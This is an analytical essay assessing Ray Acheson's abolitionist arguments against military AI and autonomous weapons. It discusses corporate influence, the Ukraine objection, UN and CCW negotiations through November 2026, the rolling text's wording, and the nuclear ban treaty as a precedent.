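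Acheson also distrusts governance because of corporate political influence. They describe how Eric Schmidt (whom the submission calls "Michael") left Google and made himself a link between Silicon Valley and the American security establishment. More recently, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) described a campaign by Palantir and Anduril to make Pentagon buying faster and less regulated. Companies with that much access could weaken rules while governments are still writing them.

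Acheson goes too far in saying of technology companies that, as long as shareholders profit, "there is no line they won't cross", though several did change their positions quickly. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) recalls that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024 and had all changed course within a year. But Anthropic has since refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons, on the grounds that the models aren't reliable enough. That refusal doesn't cover many other military uses. According to an NBC investigation that Access Now cites, Anthropic's model Claude played a role in supporting the attacks on Iran.

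Acheson calls the spread of violence one of AI's "inevitable features". But if the pressure to expand defeats every rule, it would presumably defeat a ban too, which the companies behind that pressure would have more reason to oppose. The argument works only if a ban would hold up better than detailed rules. That may be true of a weapon that inspectors can see and count, but a ban on all military AI would have to cover software that runs on ordinary computers.

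### Abolition and the demands that follow

Acheson's rejection of regulation rests on the abolitionist argument of their 2022 book *Abolishing State Violence*, which treats armies, border forces and prisons as connected parts of one system. Abolitionists want to dismantle and replace such institutions, so they are suspicious of reforms that make an institution look more acceptable and may therefore help it last longer. Acheson makes the same complaint about nuclear policy, accusing academics and think tanks of favouring small reforms that keep the nuclear establishment going.

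In the 2025 submission, Acheson applies this thinking to surveillance. They object to what they call "inherent criminality", the belief that people are dangerous because of their skin colour, ethnicity, gender or where they live. Predictive policing software and military targeting systems are both used to sort people by what they might do, whether in a neighbourhood or in a population at war. In an autonomous weapon, the same kind of sorting would lead directly to an attack. So Acheson doesn't see surveillance as a harmless early stage that governments could keep while banning the weapons.

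Acheson concludes that "technologies designed for fascist purposes cannot be re-tasked for peace and justice." Whether or not "fascist" is the right word, this claim applies better to a purpose-built kill list than to most military AI. Joris and colleagues point out that armies often build on general-purpose models and commercial products designed for other purposes.

Acheson is also less absolute in practice than in theory. They are proud of helping to get a provision on gender-based violence into the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales without abolishing them. They seem willing to accept partial measures that stop some violence, but not ones that mainly set out how armies should proceed.

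The demands in the submission follow from the whole argument, and several have nothing to do with weapons. Besides a global ban and an end to their own military use of AI, Acheson asks states to:

- pass national laws against such use
- keep personal data away from armies, police, border forces and their contractors
- cut the number of data centres and the overall use of AI

Acheson wants banks and pension funds to pledge not to invest in developing or making military AI, in addition to the pledge for tech workers and engineers. The investment pledge would be simple to apply to Anduril but much harder to apply to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, because most large pension funds hold their shares and military work is a small part of their business.

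Some tech workers have acted on similar views. In April 2026, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified US military operations.

### Ukraine, precision and the case for limits

Acheson asks each state to give up military AI even if its enemies don't. A country under invasion has an obvious reason to refuse. If Ukraine gave up military AI and Russia did not, Ukraine would probably lose more soldiers and territory. Acheson doesn't answer this objection in the submission, which mentions Ukraine as a place where AI-powered drones from the European company Helsing are in use and as evidence of the technology's harm. An antimilitarist can reply that arming one side better has never ended war in general, but that is little help to a government deciding how to defend a city this year.

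Ukraine seems to have taken a middle course, supporting discussion and voluntary rules on military AI while using the technology in war. It endorsed the A Coruña principles and co-sponsored the December 2025 resolution on military AI.

Supporters also expect AI to save lives. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 many governments told the UN secretary-general they expected better precision, fewer errors than humans make and, in some cases, better protection of civilians. Some of those governments want to buy the systems. Acheson answers that officials made the same promise about drones, and that signature strikes then caused thousands of civilian casualties. This is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show how many civilians would have died if the same governments had used ordinary bombing or ground troops.

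The argument that military AI protects soldiers is harder for Acheson to dismiss. They treat this protection mostly as a danger, since a government that risks no soldiers may be more willing to fight. But conscripts defending their own country didn't choose the war, and anyone who values every life has to count theirs too.

Others argue that modest limits would save more lives than a prohibition that no major military power will accept. Examples in Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (2026) include checks before a state buys a system, records that auditors can examine, ways to report incidents, and red lines. A ministry could adopt most of these without waiting for a treaty. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) similarly argues for turning general principles into technical and institutional measures.

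This objection works only if campaigning for a ban makes the limits less likely, and there is little evidence that it does. The events of 2026 also make the limits look less achievable than their supporters hoped. The United States wrote the 2023 declaration, then declined to sign the 2026 principles and used AI-supported targeting on a huge scale in Iran. Voluntary rules may still improve the conduct of the 45 states that endorsed them, but they don't bind the United States, whose use of AI currently matters most.

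### What happened in June 2026?

The UN held its first meeting on military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons, in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. States agreed only that they should hold more talks.

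Joris and colleagues add that most of the big technology companies took no active part either, and that delegates said little about regulating them. That omission supports Acheson's criticism of governance, because those companies hold much of the power Acheson worries about. But most of the organisations involved made narrower demands than Acheson does. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to clarify how existing law applies and identify where they need new law. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Privacy International stressed that human rights law already binds states throughout the life of an AI system, in war as well as in peace.

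The statement on AI in warfare that Access Now and Amnesty International wrote that month is closer to Acheson's position. It calls on companies and states to halt the use of AI in the "kill chain", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. WILPF, Stop Killer Robots and 135 other organisations signed it. Acheson signed as an individual, as did dozens of employees of Google and its AI laboratory.

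The statement asks states to stop using AI in targeting altogether, including systems like Lavender in which a person approves each strike. It asks companies to stop selling other decision-support software only until accountability and meaningful human control become possible. It says that no technical fix can provide these "at present", which leaves open whether one could later. Acheson's ban has no such condition, because better software would not address the profits, the surveillance or war itself.

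Signing both is consistent, because someone who wants all military AI to stop can support stopping the deadliest part first. The narrower demand is also easier to defend, because the best evidence of harm, from Gaza and Iran, concerns targeting. A person can accept that evidence without sharing Acheson's views on borders, data centres or whether a country should have an army.

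## Why does Acheson want a treaty that no state can veto?

Acheson believes that the CCW's consensus rule lets states developing autonomous weapons block restrictions on those weapons. Acheson prefers treaties that willing states negotiate outside consensus forums, as 122 states did with the nuclear ban in 2017. Much of this argument appears in reports Acheson wrote during the talks.

### The CCW Report

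Reaching Critical Will publishes the *CCW Report* on meetings in Geneva and the *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025) on talks in New York. Many issues open with a signed editorial. Acheson wrote editorials during the December 2021 review conference, but Laura Varella, the programme's coordinator, wrote the March 2026 issue, *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, and the editorial previewing the May 2025 talks in New York. Because the writer varies, it is safest to check the byline before attributing a quotation to Acheson.

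The reports include details that few others write down. In *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025), Varella records that the treaty's annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, and lists the states that had endorsed a call for negotiations.

The programme's advocacy is a problem mainly when its writers describe how many states agree with them. In an editorial on the May 2025 talks, *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS* (2025), Acheson first reports that most states supported a legally binding instrument and "several" supported an outright ban on weapons that can target people or that operate without meaningful human control. Later, Acheson writes that "most participants" want to ban all autonomous weapons that can target people, and near the end that "most states want a ban on autonomous weapons". Support for a binding instrument is well documented, but an instrument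 could regulate many of these weapons without banning them.

### The detail at stake in the rolling text

Acheson's January 2026 issue, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, is mostly plain reporting. The GGE's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held an online meeting to explain his latest changes to observers, including campaign groups and states outside the treaty. Acheson doesn't name the participants who objected.

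The *Rolling text* (2025) that they were discussing makes human judgement and control necessary for lawful use, but it lists the ways of providing them as things that states "should" do: limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission without a person's intervention. Some participants worried about the word "significantly", and a few also complained that legal reviews, testing and training were only recommendations.

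The chair had replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate" in the clause on bias. The old "or" might have let a state detect a bias and do nothing more. Some participants wanted the clause tied more closely to the principle of distinction, the legal duty to tell fighters from civilians. The clause also covers only "unintended" bias, so it doesn't cover Acheson's example of a government that deliberately writes a target profile for an ethnic group. A separate prohibition on attacking civilians would cover that case in war.

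The most disputed paragraph concerns weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. It says states should not make or stockpile these weapons, but could keep, acquire or transfer some for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said he had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Participants replied that the convention bans a whole set of weapons, and one added that the draft left out its reporting and transparency duties. Acheson's summary slightly overstates the loophole by describing it as permission to develop prohibited weapons. The draft lets states develop only countermeasures, and it requires them to keep the minimum quantity of weapons and destroy them afterwards, although states can acquire these weapons only if someone makes them.

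Some participants also wanted an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The draft has only a recommendation to restrict the weapons to "military objects", which might rule out targeting people if states took it literally. In August, the ICRC (2026) was still asking for a prohibition on systems designed or used to target humans directly. The lack of an explicit ban matters a great deal for Acheson's argument about gender and race, because that argument concerns weapons that sort people.

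The text became weaker in September. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, and that the GGE's final report dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also dropped design and development, where Acheson thinks many assumptions about gender enter a weapon. The report's scope shrank from all international law to the laws of war, which don't govern ordinary policing or border control. The report kept human control and judgment as a requirement for compliance. In March, according to Varella, the United States had rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

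### Why Acheson turned against consensus

As the 2021 CCW review conference began, Acheson's *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference* (2021) urged governments to agree to negotiate a binding instrument there, or else recognise that the work would have to move elsewhere. The prospects were already poor. Earlier that month, a GGE draft had proposed a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), a small group of states, including the United States, Britain, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to remove that mandate.

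Two days after Acheson's first editorial, delegates had a compromise under which the GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Acheson disputed that it was a compromise, writing in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021) that consensus usually produces "a capitulation" to those who profit from war. American delegates answered that the essence of multilateralism is recognising differences and continuing to work until everyone agrees. Acheson called Russia's and others' use of the consensus rule "bullying", and recommended three treaties that states had negotiated outside consensus forums: the Mine Ban Treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the TPNW. They also opposed the American alternative, a code of conduct, telling a reporter quoted in The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka) that a code agreed by consensus with the blocking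 states "would not be effective".

On the last day of the meeting, Russia kept repeating that its position had not changed. In *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, Acheson describes how this removed a reference to the harm from cluster munitions and limited the next year's talks on autonomous weapons to ten days. The United States wanted two extra days, while Cuba supported Russia.

Russia also accused its critics of being "very loud". Acheson compares this to the way people dismiss women, particularly racialised women, who contradict whoever is dominant. Acheson calls the CCW's practice a "patriarchy of consensus", in which delegates show strength by refusing to change their positions. Acheson's feminist alternative is a collective dialogue that seeks a decision "that works for the majority without harming the minority".

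Acheson says that prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons would not harm anyone, including the states that oppose it. A government that expects to need these weapons in a war would count losing them as a harm. Acheson also asks why obstructive states should be allowed to participate, which is hard to reconcile with Acheson's praise for processes open to all interested states. The basic complaint about the veto doesn't depend on the feminist analysis.

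The CCW's defenders can point to its 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which members agreed to before armies relied on the weapons. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and a consensus treaty is more likely to include the states that matter most. But the CCW failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions, and states eventually banned both outside it.

The General Assembly offered a possible alternative to the CCW in May 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*, 96 states took part in the first international meeting on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. The Assembly is open to all UN members, including the more than 60 that have not joined the CCW. Acheson reported that Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to any parallel process. Australia, speaking for 21 states, warned that going outside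 the GGE would take them "backwards rather than forwards". Amnesty International wanted the Assembly to open negotiations in 2026. Acheson asked states to "establish and conclude negotiations" but did not name a forum, a less specific conclusion than in 2021.

### What happened in November 2026?

Support for negotiations had grown quickly before the review conference. Brazil spoke for 42 states in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Midway through the conference, the campaign reported a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

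Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Most states at the conference backed a protocol by 2028.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, tracked changes to the draft through the final night. The pro-treaty states agreed to replace "protocol" with "instrument", and then accepted that the instrument could contain non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but both phrases were gone by half past three. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that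 Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

The final mandate to "elaborate" an instrument runs until 2028. The 2021 mandate's "possible measures" has become "an instrument", but the veto remains. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, also welcomed it as a significant step forward, as Ziegler notes. But Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize and later founded Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

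Neither Acheson nor WILPF appears to have published a response by early December. The final night resembles Acheson's 2021 description of blocking states forcing the majority to accept "something rather than nothing".

### The nuclear ban as a model

Acheson's book *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy* (2021) describes how campaigners and willing governments got around a similar obstacle. Nuclear disarmament talks had been stuck for years in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block work. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Survivors described their experiences, and relief organisations said they could not cope with the aftermath of an explosion. The conferences shifted the discussion from whether deterrence works to whether anyone could help the victims.

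The campaigners also moved their effort to the UN General Assembly. An Assembly working group recommended negotiations, and in December 2016 the Assembly voted for them by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The nuclear-armed states could not block the talks, though they could stay away. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

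Opponents portrayed the campaigners as emotional and unrealistic. When the negotiations opened, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall and said that as a mother and a daughter she wanted a world without nuclear weapons, "but we have to be realistic". Acheson rejects the idea that feeling makes an argument irrational. They think fear is a reasonable response to what nuclear weapons do, and that it is unrealistic to expect governments to threaten each other with them indefinitely without a disaster. Survivors' testimony helped counter the charge because it was both moving and factual.

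Acheson took part in the campaign, so the book is more useful for understanding the campaign's tactics than its effect on nuclear-armed states. None of those states has joined the treaty. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated that they had about 12,240 warheads in total in January 2025. The treaty has not succeeded in reducing arsenals so far.

Supporters reply that a ban can work slowly by making a weapon shameful to own and harder to finance. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would stop investing in makers of nuclear weapons. The treaty may have contributed, but ABP dropped tobacco companies at the same time, which suggests a broader change in its ethics policy.

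The bans on landmines and cluster munitions provide stronger evidence. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2016 the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, Textron, announced that it would stop making them and partly blamed the political climate, although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them.

Both treaties have lost members since then. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Ukraine has said it is suspending its obligations under the mine treaty. All six countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty. About 160 states remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, so the stigma still has some effect, but it didn't stop governments that feared an invasion from leaving. If Russia stayed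 out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the same countries would again face a neighbour that the ban doesn't bind.

### Could the model work for autonomous weapons?

Autonomy is harder to define and verify than a nuclear warhead. Making a warhead requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. An autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. A minefield leaves evidence in the ground, but a crater doesn't show whether the weapon that made it was autonomous. Some participants in January also feared that adding "identify" to "select and engage" would narrow the rolling text's definition, presumably because a state could claim that a person had already identified the targets.

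Autonomous weapons are in one respect a more promising subject for a treaty than nuclear weapons, because some important military powers could join from the start. France and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, were among the 42 states ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, although France had boycotted the 2017 nuclear talks. *Code and Conflict*, an analysis from the German political foundation FES, argues that legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians even if not every state joined.

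Those who want to negotiate outside the CCW could ask the General Assembly to vote to open negotiations. They would have broad support, since 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of the Assembly's committees in October 2026. But voting for a resolution commits a state to little, and states that support negotiations in Geneva might not support moving them to New York. A willing government could instead host a separate process, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Its organisers could ask participants to accept the goal of a ban from the start, though fewer states might take part.

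Some campaigners think Acheson's focus on procedure is a distraction. Article 36, a British group whose founders wrote *Sex and Drone Strikes* with Acheson, has called complaining about the CCW's procedures "pointless" and recommends using its meetings to build a collective commitment to a treaty. The rise from 42 supporters to 98 is evidence for that approach because most of it happened around CCW meetings, though those meetings couldn't turn the support into negotiations.

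Other critics oppose a ban but still want standards for autonomous weapons. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would fail because weapons become autonomous in small steps, and no step is obviously the one that makes them unacceptable. They preferred to develop standards gradually, beginning with each government's own reviews. The rolling text already includes such reviews, so a treaty and gradual standards may be compatible. But gradual standards would leave the first decisions to the governments building the weapons, which is also Acheson's main complaint about consensus.

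Meaningful human control may not provide the clear line that a treaty needs either. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in 2015 against defining it as a degree of control that soldiers have rarely had in war, because such a definition would not help much to show what autonomy changes. Under a weak definition, a 20-second check could qualify as meaningful control. Even a binding treaty based on the rolling text would not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender.
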